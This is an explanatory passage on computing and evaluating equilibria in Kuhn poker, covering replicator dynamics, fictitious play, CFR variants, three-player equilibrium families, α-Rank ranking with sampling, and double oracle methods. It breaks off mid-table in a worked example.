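The weights on sequences must be consistent. The empty sequence has weight 1, and the weight of "Queen, check" must equal the combined weight of "Queen, check, call" and "Queen, check, fold". Gatti, Panozzo and Restelli (2018), in *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games*, proved that the ordinary replicator rule breaks these constraints. They used a small game of their own as the counterexample, but the same failure occurs in Kuhn poker.

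In discrete time, the ordinary rule multiplies each weight by its own payoff divided by the average payoff. This requires positive payoffs, so we add 3 chips to every result. At the half-and-half start, with no first-player bets and q = x = 1/2, the average payoff is 3 − 1/24 = 71/24.

| Sequence | Weight now | Ordinary rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, check | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Queen, check, call | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.507 |
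| Queen, check, fold | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.493 |

Under the ordinary rule, the weight of "Queen, check" falls to 0.11, while its two continuations add up to 0.18. The empty sequence drops to zero because no hand ends there. These errors occur because the rule treats a sequence as a complete plan. For "Queen, check", it counts only hands that end right after that check, and ignores hands in which the player went on to call or fold, or held another card.

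Gatti and colleagues instead test each sequence inside a complete strategy. To score "Queen, check, call", the player follows that sequence whenever they hold the Queen and keeps to the current strategy everywhere else. The combined strategy earns 72/24 on average, so the weight becomes 0.5 × 72/71 = 0.507. The folding version earns 70/24, which gives 0.493, and the two weights add up to 1.

Researchers proved that the corrected rule always respects the constraints and makes the population evolve just as it does under the replicator rule applied to whole plans. An analyst can therefore study the same population, including its cycles, with 13 numbers per seat.

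### Fictitious play

If cycling play averages out to an equilibrium, an algorithm can simulate the play and return its average. The oldest such method is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In every round, each player makes a best response to the opponent's average play so far. Julia Robinson proved that same year that the averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* links fictitious play to the replicator model, since time averages of replicator paths behave in the long run like a process in which players gradually switch to best responses.

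The two-by-two game shows the convergence. The first player starts by calling and the second by bluffing, and each keeps their current move when tied. After 4 rounds, the first player has always called and the second has bluffed once. After 97 rounds, the averages are 46% calling and 33% bluffing, and the players' combined possible gain from switching within this game has fallen from 0.125 to 0.022 chips. Progress is slow because the runs of identical moves get longer as the averages become harder to shift.

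Surprisingly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found that fictitious play got stuck on Kuhn poker in a comparison with two versions of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Exploitability here is the sum of both players' possible gains.

| Iterations | CFR | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0466 | 0.0216 | 0.3235 |
| 500 | 0.0244 | 0.0098 | 0.3313 |
| 1,000 | 0.0130 | 0.0099 | 0.3323 |
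| 2,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0076 | 0.3328 |

According to the survey, this happened because its program computed best responses separately at each information set and treated the opponent's two possible cards as equally likely. They are equally likely before any betting, but a bet changes the odds. The convergence theorem assumes true best responses over whole plans, so it does not apply to this program.

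The figure of 0.33 follows from that shortcut. A player with the Queen who faces a bet and thinks Jack and King equally likely expects to break even by calling and to lose 1 by folding, so the program always calls with the Queen in both seats, whatever the opponent has been doing. Bluffing with the Jack loses money against opponents who always call with the Queen, so bluffing stops, and the best opening with a King is to bet. The five probabilities end up at j = 0 and q = k = 1 for the first player, and x = 0 and y = 1 for the second.

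Each of these strategies is a best response to the other under the wrong odds, so play stops changing, except that the first player is indifferent between betting the Queen and checking it with a plan to call. Under the correct odds, a player facing a bet should fold the Queen, because the bettor never bluffs. The first player could gain 1/6 of a chip per hand by folding it after checking, and the second player could gain 1/6 by folding it to a bet. These gains add up to 1/3, the level where the survey's curve flattens out.

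A simple average over rounds could also introduce an error. As with mixed strategies, the first player's average probability of calling after a check depends on how often they check in each round, so the correct average weights each round by the player's own probability of reaching that information set.

In Kuhn poker, this affects only the first player's decision after checking and facing a bet, because the second player acts once per hand. It cannot explain the 0.33, since the program makes the same choice at that point in every round.

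### Counterfactual regret minimisation

CFR avoids the mistake about the odds by weighting each situation correctly. For a move a at information set I, the counterfactual value is

v(I, a) = sum over the situations h in I of (probability that the cards and the opponent lead to h) × (expected payoff after making move a at h).

The value is called "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own probability of reaching I, as if they had been trying to get there. The regret for a move in one round is its counterfactual value minus the value of the player's current mix of moves. CFR adds up each move's regrets over all rounds so far. It then chooses the next round's mix by regret matching, which plays each move with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

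In the two-by-two game with q = x = 1/2, calling is worth 1/12 more than folding. The regrets are +1/24 for calling and −1/24 for folding, so the first player always calls in round two. The second player regrets having bluffed and stops bluffing. In round two, folding would therefore have earned 1/6 more than calling, which brings the total regrets to 1/24 for calling and 3/24 for folding, so the first player calls a quarter of the time in round three. The current strategy changes far more from round to round than in the replicator model, but the average strategy converges to equilibrium.

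CFR+ resets any negative total to zero after every round. In the example, folding would start round two at 0 instead of −1/24. So a move that did badly for a long time can return as soon as it starts doing well, without first making up for its earlier losses. CFR+ also gives later rounds more weight in the average. In 2015, researchers used it to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized two-player poker game.

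The survey found that CFR+ got below an exploitability of 0.01 after 340 iterations and CFR after 930. Both curves oscillate, which the survey attributes to the average strategy moving along the line of equilibria. These results are far better than the theory guarantees. The standard bound for CFR is proportional to the number of information sets and the payoff range, divided by the square root of the number of iterations. For Kuhn poker, with a constant of 1, the bound after 2,000 iterations is about 1.5 chips, while the measured exploitability was 0.009.

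*Convergence analysis and acceleration of the smoothing methods for solving extensive-form games* (Habara, Fukuda and Yamashita, 2023) compares CFR+ with the excessive gap technique, which solves a smoothed version of the game and gradually removes the smoothing. The technique's error is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/T after T iterations, against 1/√T for CFR+. Despite this stronger guarantee, it performed similarly to CFR+ on Kuhn poker and converged more slowly on Leduc hold'em, a larger game with six cards and two betting rounds.

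### Making the current strategy converge

Averaging strategies works well when a program can store a probability for every information set. It is much harder with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Perolat and colleagues therefore looked for a way to make the current strategy converge.

Their remedy is an extra term in the reward. For every move, the player also receives

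−η ln(π(a)/μ(a)),

where π(a) is the player's current probability of the move, μ(a) is a fixed reference probability, and η sets the strength. Moves that the player makes more often than the reference now cost something. If the reference is even mixing and the term has the same strength at every information set, the equation for callers becomes

d/dt ln(q/(1 − q)) = (3x − 1)/6 − η ln(q/(1 − q)),

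and the one for bluffers changes in the same way. The new term acts like friction, so the loops turn into inward spirals. Perolat and colleagues proved that the distance to the equilibrium of the modified game shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt). They measured distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. At η = 0.1 the distance at least halves every 7 units of time, a small fraction of a lap.

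However, the modified game has a different equilibrium. At η = 0.1, 48% call and 32% bluff, instead of a third each. At η = 0.01, 35% call and 32% bluff, but the guaranteed halving time rises to 69.

To get rid of this error, they solve the modified game, use its solution as the new reference, and repeat. In the two-by-two game with η = 0.1, the solutions spiral in towards one third:

| Stage | Callers | Bluffers |
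|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 32% |
| 2 | 39% | 26% |
| 3 | 32% | 27% |
| 4 | 30% | 31% |

With a fixed η, the convergence proof covers all of Kuhn poker, because the logarithm keeps every move in use. The modified game also has only one equilibrium, instead of the original game's line of equilibria. The proof for the repeated version assumes that every equilibrium of the original game uses every move. The two-by-two game meets that condition, but Kuhn poker does not, even without its dominated moves, because some moves are never played at the ends of the line, k = 0 and k = 1. Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the result still holds in such cases.

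In the reduced game, changing the reference does not change the constant product, so if the repeated method starts from even mixing, it can only converge to the equilibrium with k ≈ 0.60.

They illustrated both versions on Kuhn poker, storing a probability for each information set. One set of runs kept the reference fixed, and another replaced it every 20,000 or 40,000 steps. They also trained neural networks on Kuhn poker and three larger games. On Leduc poker, the network did best when η decayed from 1 to 0.05, reaching an exploitability of 0.10, summed over both players. Neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method that trains a separate network to represent the average strategy, had reached 0.12. They warn that training might diverge when η is too low.

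The same work suggests why the current strategy converged in some earlier experiments on Leduc poker, even though theory guaranteed convergence only for the average strategy. Those experiments added an entropy bonus to the reward, which has a similar damping effect.

Under regret matching, the players' current strategies can also fail to settle at the equilibrium. Cai and colleagues ran RM+, the rule that CFR+ applies at each information set, on a three-by-three game with a single equilibrium. After 100,000 iterations, the gains each player could make by deviating alone from the current strategies still summed to around 0.1. They proved that two modified versions, extragradient RM+ and smooth predictive RM+, converge in matrix games, and tested them on the matrix form of Kuhn poker. Both avoid the sudden jumps in strategy that occur when all of a player's regret totals are close to zero.

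In a game with a line of equilibria, exploitability can go to zero while the strategy keeps drifting along the line. Cai and colleagues distinguish this from convergence to a single point, which they proved for their two versions.

Researchers have since looked for similar results in games with several moves, using CFR as the learning algorithm. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) adds a reward term to CFR and proves that the current strategy eventually converges to an approximate perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium allows for players sometimes making any move by mistake, so every information set matters. Kuhn poker is one of the paper's test games.

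*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) tested a range of algorithms on games that included Kuhn and Leduc poker. With three exceptions, the current strategy's distance from equilibrium appeared to shrink by a constant factor per iteration. The paper describes this as unexplained for games with several moves.

New methods get much closer to equilibrium on Kuhn poker than older ones. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) measured how much the two players could gain in total by deviating from their current strategies. For RM+, this total was 0.11 after 2,000 iterations and 0.21 after 5,000, so it was no closer to equilibrium. Three new variants were below 10⁻¹⁵ after 2,000 iterations. One of them, which updates the first player before the second in every round, reached the limit of numerical precision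 in 90 iterations.

Convergence took much longer in Leduc poker. Over the last tenth of a 20,000-iteration run, the version with alternating updates had a median error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻² when both players updated at once. The oscillations ended for all the new variants only in runs of up to 100,000 iterations. Once they ended, the error fell by a factor of ten about every 10,000 iterations. The paper leaves open how to extend its analysis from payoff matrices to move sequences.

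## How are trained agents ranked when three or four players take part?

In two-player Kuhn poker, whatever one player loses the other wins, and the convergence results depend on that. With three players, a chip that one player loses can go to either opponent. Different equilibria can then give the same player different payoffs, so it is harder to say what a ranking of agents should measure.

### Three players and four cards

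The three-player game adds an Ace, which beats the King. Each player antes one chip, and the dealer gives each player one card and sets the fourth aside. The players act in turn, and each can check or bet one chip until somebody bets. The others must then call or fold in turn. Suppose the players hold Queen, King and Ace in that order. The first two check, the third bets, the first folds and the second calls. The third player wins the pot of 5 chips, for a profit of 3.

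In three-player Kuhn poker, each of the 24 deals allows 13 betting sequences, so there are 312 possible plays, compared with 30 in the two-player game. Each player has 16 information sets. Ignoring choices that a player's own earlier moves rule out, the first player has 6,561 plans, the second 10,000 and the third 65,536. These form about 4.3 trillion combinations, compared with 1,728 for two players, which makes it impractical to write out the full payoff table.

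### A family of equilibria

Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found infinitely many equilibria of this game. They ran a version of CFR many times with different random seeds, looked for a pattern in the solutions, and then proved that every strategy combination fitting the pattern is an equilibrium. To prove this, they wrote each player's average winnings as a formula in the move probabilities and checked that no player can gain by changing any one of their own probabilities.

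In every equilibrium of the family, the first player always checks. If the second player checks too, the third always bets the Ace, always checks the King, and bluffs with the Jack and the Queen at rates that add up to 1/2. For example, the third player can bluff half the time with the Queen and never with the Jack.

After the first player checks, the second player can bet the Ace and bluff with the Jack or Queen, provided that their betting rate with the Ace is twice the sum of their bluffing rates with the other two cards. The factor of two comes from the first player's decision whether to call with a King. If the second player bets and the third folds, the third can't have the Ace, because they would have called with it. That leaves two deals in which the second player has the Ace, one in which they have the Jack and one in which they have the Queen. A call costs 1 chip and can win a pot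 of 4, so it breaks even when four times the combined bluffing rate equals twice the Ace-betting rate.

In the simplest members of the family, the second player bluffs with the Jack and the Queen at the same rate b, which lies between 0 and 1/4. The average winnings per hand are then −(1/2 + b)/24 for the first player, −1/48 for the second and (1 + b)/24 for the third.

| Second player after a check | First player | Second player | Third player |
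|---|---|---|---|
| never bets (b = 0) | −1/48 | −1/48 | +1/24 |
| bluffs with 1/4 of Jacks and Queens, always bets the Ace (b = 1/4) | −1/32 | −1/48 | +5/96 |

The second player loses 1/48 of a chip per hand either way, but can move up to 1/96 of a chip from the first player to the third by bluffing. The bluff forces a first player with a King to guess and gives an extra chip to a third player with the Ace.

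The case b = 0 can be checked by hand. The first two players always check at first, so the result can differ from a checked-down hand only when the third player bets, either with an Ace or as a bluff. In two of the 24 deals, the third player has the Ace and the second has the King. The second player calls half the time in those deals, and each call earns the third player one extra chip. This averages 1/24 of a chip per hand, which is the third player's whole profit because the bluffs break even.

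### Why there is no single best strategy

In a two-player zero-sum game, players can choose their equilibrium strategies independently, and each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. Neither property is guaranteed with three players.

Szafron and colleagues give an example in which all three players use strategies from the family, but from different equilibria. The second player sometimes calls the third player's bet with a Queen, which makes sense if the third player bluffs with the Jack. But the third player's strategy bluffs only with the Queen, so the call can't win. The second player loses 1/32 per hand instead of 1/48 and could do better by switching strategies, so the three strategies together aren't an equilibrium.

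Some members of the family are safer than others. If all players stay within the family, a second player who bluffs equally often with the Jack and Queen never loses more than 1/48, and a third player who bluffs only with the Queen always wins at least 1/24. These guarantees don't apply against an opponent who plays a strategy outside the family. Szafron and colleagues left open whether the game has equilibria outside the family.

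Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, studies a smaller game with a clearer conflict. Only the third player can bet, and the only possible bluff is with the Jack. The first player can catch bluffs by calling with the King. The second player always calls with the King and can also call with the Queen. If the pot starts at 8 chips, there are three equilibria, and two of them differ in who does the bluff-catching:

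- The second player calls with a third of their Queens and the first always folds the King. Compared with checking the hand down, each of them loses 1/18 of a chip on average.
- The first player calls with a third of their Kings and the second always folds the Queen. The first player then loses 1/16 and the second 7/144, which is slightly less than 1/18.

When one player may be bluffing, each of the other two would rather let the other call. But if both do this, the third player can profit by bluffing more. Billingham also points out that in repeated play two players could form an alliance, each using equilibrium strategies to pass winnings to the other. An agent's average result can therefore depend on which player its opponents favour, even if nobody makes a mistake.

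### What happens when players adjust

*Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker*, also by Billingham, lets all three players bet but makes the Jack a dead card, so a player holding it must check or fold. This reduces the number of unknown probabilities from 23 to 11, few enough to find every equilibrium with computer algebra. There are ten types of solution, depending on the size of the pot, and three equilibria coexist in each of three ranges of pot size.

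With the usual pot of 3, this game gives the same winnings as the family found by Szafron and colleagues, including the second player's fixed loss of 1/48 and power to shift up to 1/96 between the other two players. That power exists only at isolated pot sizes. The second player has it at 3 and 3.5, and the first player has a similar power at 5. The usual stakes are therefore a special case, as they are for the line of equilibria in the two-player game. *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards* (Billingham, 2018) traces the equilibria of the unrestricted game as the pot grows and finds a very complicated curve even with few cards.

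Billingham then let the players adjust their probabilities. Each probability f changes at the rate 24 · f(1 − f) · (change in the player's winnings per unit of f). This rule has the same form as the replicator equations for the two-player game. None of the simulated runs settled at an equilibrium.

| Pot | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | regular cycles of bluffing by the third player and calling by the second |
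| 3 to 3.21 | irregular for 1,000 to 10,000 time units |
| 3.21 to 4 | regular or nearly regular cycles |
| 4 to 4.31 | irregular |
| above 4.31 | a mix of regular and nearly regular cycles |

After the irregular phases, every probability drifted close to 0 or 1, which Billingham thinks is probably an artefact of the equations. The players' average profits were much more regular than their strategies, and stayed close to the profits at one of the equilibria even in the irregular runs. So an analyst could predict roughly how much each seat earns in this game without being able to predict the players' strategies.

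### Computing an equilibrium directly

CFR often gets close to an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, but no theorem guarantees that it will. Ganzfried's *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) instead writes down the conditions for an equilibrium and gives them to a general-purpose solver. Each sequence of a player's moves has one unknown for how often the player uses it and another for how much they would lose by using it instead of their best option. At an equilibrium the product of the two must be zero, because players only use sequences that involve no such loss.

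The problem is hard because it multiplies unknowns together. The solver divides their possible values into smaller and smaller boxes and discards boxes that can't contain a solution. It found an equilibrium in 2.47 seconds after Ganzfried removed plainly bad moves such as calling with the Jack, but it couldn't solve the full game within 24 hours.

One reason was that some of the unknowns had no upper limit, so their boxes were infinite. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) proved limits for them. For example, payoffs in three-player Kuhn poker run from −2 to +4, so no sequence can lower a player's payoff by more than 6. Eight versions of the program with different limits all solved the full game in under 17 seconds, while the solver without limits found nothing in 300 seconds. Tighter limits didn't always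 help, as adding a limit on one group of unknowns slowed the fastest version from 0.64 to 16.3 seconds. Each time comes from a single run, so small differences between versions mean little.

In all eight solutions, no player could gain more than 10⁻¹² by switching. But each run returns only one equilibrium, so the method doesn't show which one an agent should play or whether others exist outside the known family.

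### How α-Rank works

α-Rank avoids choosing an equilibrium. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed it as a way to rank agents in games with any number of players. The analyst starts with a few trained agents for each seat and estimates the average winnings of every seat in every combination. A combination with one agent per seat is called a profile.

The model has a population of m players for each seat, all using the same agent. Occasionally, one player tries a different agent, which either spreads to the whole population or dies out before anyone tries another. If it spreads, the profile changes in that seat, and the process continues from there.

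The chance that the new agent takes over follows from a simple copying rule. Let Δ be the newcomer's winnings minus those of the established agent, with the other seats unchanged. When a player compares notes with someone using the other agent, the chance of copying is a logistic function of the difference in winnings, multiplied by a number α that sets how strongly payoffs matter. However many players already use the new agent, it is e^(−αΔ) times as likely to lose a user next as to gain one. A single newcomer therefore takes over with probability

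1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ) + e^(−2αΔ) + … + e^(−(m−1)αΔ)).

The denominator is a geometric series, so the probability of moving from one profile to the next is

η · (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ)),

where η is 1 divided by the number of possible one-seat changes. If the two agents do equally well, the formula becomes η/m.

With m = 50, a newcomer with αΔ = 1 has a 63% chance of taking over. The chance is 2% for one that does equally well and 0.07% for one with αΔ = −0.1. As α grows, better newcomers almost always take over, worse ones almost never do, and equal ones still do so one time in m.

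These moves form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. When α is finite, any profile can eventually lead to any other, so the chain has a unique long-run distribution, which gives the share of time the populations spend at each profile. α-Rank orders the profiles by that share. In practice, the analyst raises α until the order stops changing.

For large α, the ranking depends almost entirely on the response graph. This graph has a node for each profile and an arrow from one profile to another wherever a single player could switch agents without lowering their own payoff. Some groups of profiles have arrows leading in but none leading out, and the long-run distribution concentrates on those groups. If such a group contains only one profile, that profile is a pure-strategy equilibrium.

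The method is closely related to replicator dynamics. If m is very large and a population contains only two agents, the copying rule becomes a variant of the replicator equation. For the whole game, Omidshafiei and colleagues proved that every stable region where replicator paths settle permanently contains at least one closed group in the response graph. The graph does not show what happens inside the region, where the populations use mixtures of agents.

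### A worked example

The small two-player table of Cautious and Trapper against Tight, Bluffer and Sceptic illustrates the calculation. From any profile, the first player can switch to one other plan and the second player to two, so there are three possible one-seat changes and η = 1/3. For large α, each improving switch has probability 1/3 per step, and each switch between tied plans has probability 1/150 when m = 50.

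| Profile | First player's winnings | Who gains by switching | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Tight | 0 | second player, to Bluffer | 1/8 |
| Cautious, Bluffer | −1/3 | first player, to Trapper | 1/4 |
| Cautious, Sceptic | +1/6 | second player, to Bluffer or Tight | 1/8 |
| Trapper, Tight | 0 | second player, to Sceptic | 1/8 |
| Trapper, Bluffer | +1/3 | second player, to Sceptic or Tight | 1/8 |
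| Trapper, Sceptic | −1/2 | first player, to Cautious | 1/4 |

The shares balance the flow into and out of each profile. For example, the populations leave Cautious–Bluffer with probability 1/3 per step and enter it with the same probability from either Cautious–Tight or Cautious–Sceptic. Its share must therefore equal the sum of theirs, which is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

The two top-ranked profiles are the worst ones for the first player. They rank highest because the first player has only one other plan, so the populations can leave each profile in only one way. When the second player is losing, there are two ways to leave, so the populations leave sooner. A profile's share therefore shows how long it lasts, which isn't the same as how good its agents are.

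The result also differs from the equilibrium, in which the second player never uses Tight when only these plans are available. Under α-Rank, the second population spends a quarter of its time on Tight. Omidshafiei and colleagues find a similar difference in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, where the equilibrium probabilities are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16 but α-Rank gives each move a third. They regard the difference as intended, because α-Rank describes how populations change and doesn't recommend how to play.

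Duplicate plans change the ranking too. If the first player's list contains two identical copies of Cautious, Trapper–Sceptic has two ways out instead of one, and its share falls from 1/4 to about 1/7. An analyst should therefore remove the first player's duplicate plans before computing any ranking in Kuhn poker.

### Ranking agents from fictitious play

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to three-player and four-player Kuhn poker, using a five-card deck for the four-player game. They built the agents by fictitious play. The round 0 agent plays at random, the round 1 agent is an approximate best response to it, and the round 2 and round 3 agents are approximate best responses to the average of all earlier rounds. With four agents per seat, there are 4³ = 64 profiles for three players and 4⁴ = 256 for four.

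The five highest-ranked profiles in each game were as follows, with the round of the agent in each seat listed in playing order.

| Rank | Three players | Share | Four players | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 22% | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 8% |
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 14% | 2, 3, 3, 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 3, 2, 3 | 12% | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 2, 2, 3 | 9% | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 3, 1, 3 | 8% | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6% |

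Later agents mostly did better than earlier ones, and no profile with a random player reached the top twelve in either game. However, the advantage of later agents varies by seat. In the three-player game, the top seven profiles all have the round 3 agent in the third seat and together account for 74% of the time, while in the first seat the round 2 and round 3 agents do about equally well. In the four-player game, the top four profiles all have an older agent in the last seat, so the newest agent isn't the most durable in that seat.

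The shares are small, especially with four players, where the top twelve profiles together account for only about 60% of the time. The populations keep moving among many profiles, and the exact order of the top few probably means little.

The experiment shows that α-Rank can handle games with more than two players, which earlier methods based on plots of replicator paths could not do. It provides less evidence of how good the agents are, because they all come from a single short run of fictitious play, which has no convergence guarantee with three players, and the table includes no equilibrium strategy for comparison. Adding a few of the equilibria found by Szafron and colleagues would have been an easy test. An equilibrium agent might not have ranked first, since α-Rank doesn't measure exploitability.

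The calculation takes little compute for games of this size. Each of the 64 three-player profiles leads to only nine others, and the time to find the long-run distribution grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles. The main limit is the number of profiles, which multiplies with each extra player.

### How many hands a ranking needs

The payoffs in such a table usually come from sampled games, and errors in them can reverse arrows in the response graph. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) studies how many samples α-Rank needs. One of its test cases is three-player Kuhn poker with three agents per seat, which gives 27 profiles.

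With a finite α and the same number of samples for every profile, a reasonably accurate ranking required on the order of 1,000 samples per profile. The theorem for this case is of no practical help because, for 27 profiles, its formula for the required number of samples includes a factor larger than 10⁸⁰.

The theorem for very large α is more useful, because then only the direction of each arrow matters. If every arrow corresponds to a payoff gap of at least Δ, and no payoff is larger than M in size, the whole graph is correct with probability 1 − δ when the number of samples per profile exceeds

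8 · M² · ln(2 · profiles · players / δ) / Δ².

For the Kuhn table with M = 1 and δ = 0.1, gaps of 0.1 require about 5,900 samples per profile, and gaps of 0.01 require about 590,000.

An analyst rarely knows the gaps in advance, so Rowland and colleagues designed ResponseGraphUCB, an algorithm that adapts as it samples. It lists every pair of profiles that differ in one player's agent, 81 pairs in the Kuhn table. For each payoff it keeps a running average and a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with high probability. When the intervals for a pair no longer overlap, the algorithm draws the arrow between them and crosses the pair off. It samples only profiles that belong to a pair still on the list, and it stops when the list is empty.

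Rowland and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the next profile and several kinds of interval. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are designed for counts of wins and losses, needed fewer samples than intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality. In randomly generated games, a relaxed version needed only about a tenth as many samples as the other methods and still got most arrows right. The Kuhn poker results followed the same pattern.

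The Kuhn rankings varied more from run to run than rankings of ten simulated football agents. Rowland and colleagues suspect this is because more of the payoff gaps in the poker table are close to zero. At 1,000 samples per profile, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 0.02, so random error often decides the direction of an arrow when the gap is smaller than that.

However, none of these samples were hands of poker. Rowland and colleagues took a finished payoff table and simulated each match as a random draw, in which a player wins with the probability in the table. This is a reasonable model of a noisy match between two complex programs, but real hands of Kuhn poker differ in ways that affect the number of samples:

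- A real hand pays between −2 and +4 chips. Clopper–Pearson intervals don't apply to such payoffs, so the most efficient versions of the algorithm would need a different interval.
- If the agents don't randomise, the 24 deals give a profile's exact payoffs, as the six deals do with two players. With M = 4 and δ = 0.1, the theorem would ask for about 545,000 random hands per profile to be sure of detecting the smallest possible gap, 1/24.
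- Separate win-or-lose draws don't allow an analyst to reduce noise by reusing the same deals for two agents.

The figure of 1,000 samples is a guide to ranking agents from noisy match results, but it overstates how much play is needed to rank real Kuhn agents.

### Why exact ties defeat the sampler

ResponseGraphUCB never finishes comparing two agents that earn exactly the same on average, because their confidence intervals shrink towards the same number and keep overlapping. A better stopping rule wouldn't solve this. No finite number of samples can distinguish a tie from a very small gap, so a rule that stops on ties will sometimes stop too early on small gaps. Rowland and colleagues therefore exclude ties from their guarantees.

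Kuhn poker has many ties, both in the two-player matrix and in the three-player family. In that family, a second player can change their bluffing rate without changing their own winnings, so the sampler could never finish comparing two second-seat agents that differ only in that rate. Stronger agents are more likely to cause this problem, because a player who mixes between moves at an equilibrium must be indifferent between them.

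In the worked example, Cautious and Trapper both earn 0 against Tight. If an analyst lets noise settle this tie, the resulting arrow is meaningless but decides which profile comes first. If Cautious happens to score higher in the samples, the share of Cautious–Bluffer rises from 1/4 to 2/7 and that of Trapper–Sceptic falls to 3/14. If Trapper scores higher, the two shares swap.

Rowland and colleagues' second algorithm reports this kind of uncertainty by computing the lowest and highest share each profile could have, given a confidence interval for every payoff. A profile's long-run share is 1 divided by the average number of steps the populations take to return to it, so the algorithm can find these bounds by solving a shortest-path problem. In the example, with only the tied arrow still unresolved, the algorithm would give both Cautious–Bluffer and Trapper–Sceptic a range from 3/14 to 2/7,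 so the analyst would know not to rank one above the other.

Another option is to treat any gap below a threshold as a tie. In three-player Kuhn poker with pure strategies, the threshold could be just under 1/24.

### Sampling what matters for the ranking

Many arrows hardly affect the ranking. If the populations almost never visit two weak profiles, it makes little difference which of them is better, but ResponseGraphUCB keeps sampling until it has settled every pair. In *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021) instead choose the samples likely to reveal the most about the final ranking.

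The αIG algorithm keeps a statistical model with an estimate and an uncertainty for every payoff. Payoff tables drawn at random from the model lead to different rankings, and the spread of these rankings measures how uncertain the result is. Before each real sample, the algorithm simulates sampling each cell in turn, updates the model with the simulated result, and recalculates the spread. It then samples the cell expected to reduce the spread the most. The model can also include prior knowledge, such as which payoffs are likely to be similar.

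In Rashid and colleagues' tests on small artificial games, αIG was competitive with ResponseGraphUCB because it concentrated on the payoffs that mattered to the ranking. However, αIG needs more computation. Choosing a single cell to sample in a four-by-four game takes 16 × 10 × 500 = 80,000 calculations of α-Rank. That is worthwhile if a sample is a two-hour video game match, but not if it is a hand of Kuhn poker. They also tested a version that needs less computation, which measures how far a sample would shift the distribution of rankings, and got similar results.

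They developed the method for two-player games in which both players choose from the same list of agents, though they say it extends easily to more players. It handles ties better than ResponseGraphUCB in that it always finishes, because it runs for a fixed number of samples. But its model treats payoffs as continuous quantities, which gives an exact tie a probability of zero. When two agents are equal, the random tables will still put one ahead, so the algorithm can waste samples trying to determine which is better.

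## Can a good strategy be found by adding one strategy at a time?

Sampling and ranking both start from a list of strategies already chosen, and a bad list can give misleading results. In the small table from the rules of the game, for example, Trapper looked safe when Sceptic was left out. Double oracle, which H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, builds the list as it runs. It suits games with too many strategies to write down, provided a program can work out the best reply to any given opponent.

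### How the method works

The analyst starts with one plan for each seat and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game that contains only the plans found so far.
2. For each seat, find a best response in the full game to the opponent's side of that solution.
3. Add the new plans. If neither best response improves on the solution, stop.

The "oracle" is whatever program finds the best response, and there are two because each seat needs its own.

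The best responses also show how close the method is to finishing, because they bound the true value of the game to the first player. That value can't be higher than what the first player's best response earns against the second player's current mixture, or lower than what the first player's current mixture earns against the second player's best response. The gap between these bounds is the sum of the players' possible gains, or NashConv. When it reaches zero, the solution of the small game is an equilibrium of the full game. Until then, each round adds at least one new plan, so in a finite game the process must end.

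Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which a team led by Marc Lanctot introduced in 2017, uses the same loop. It replaces the exact best response with an agent trained by reinforcement learning and lets the analyst choose how to solve the small game.

### A run on Kuhn's matrix

Kuhn's reduced matrix has eight plans for the first player and four for the second. If an opponent avoids plainly bad moves, at least one best response does too, so the reduced matrix gives the same exploitability as the full one. In this run, the plan called Gambler has the first player bluff with the Jack, fold the Queen to a bet and trap with the King. Catcher has the first player check every card, then call with the Queen or King. Loose has the second player bluff with the Jack and call with the Queen.

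The run below starts from Cautious against Tight. All numbers are chips per hand.

| Round | Plans added | Solution of the small game | First player's average | Possible gains (first, second) | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cautious; Tight | Cautious against Tight | 0 | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Gambler; Bluffer | Gambler against Bluffer | 0 | 1/3, 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 2 | Trapper; Loose | Trapper against Loose | −1/6 | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |
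| 3 | Catcher; Sceptic | Cautious 6/15, Catcher 7/15, Gambler 2/15; Tight, Bluffer and Sceptic 1/3 each | −1/18 | 0, 0 | 0 |

At the start, Tight folds every Queen to a bet, so bluffing with the Jack pays and the first player adds Gambler. Cautious folds the Queen to any bet, so the second player adds Bluffer. In round 2 the small game looks like this, in totals over the six deals:

| | Tight | Bluffer | Loose |
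|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 0 | −2 | −1 |
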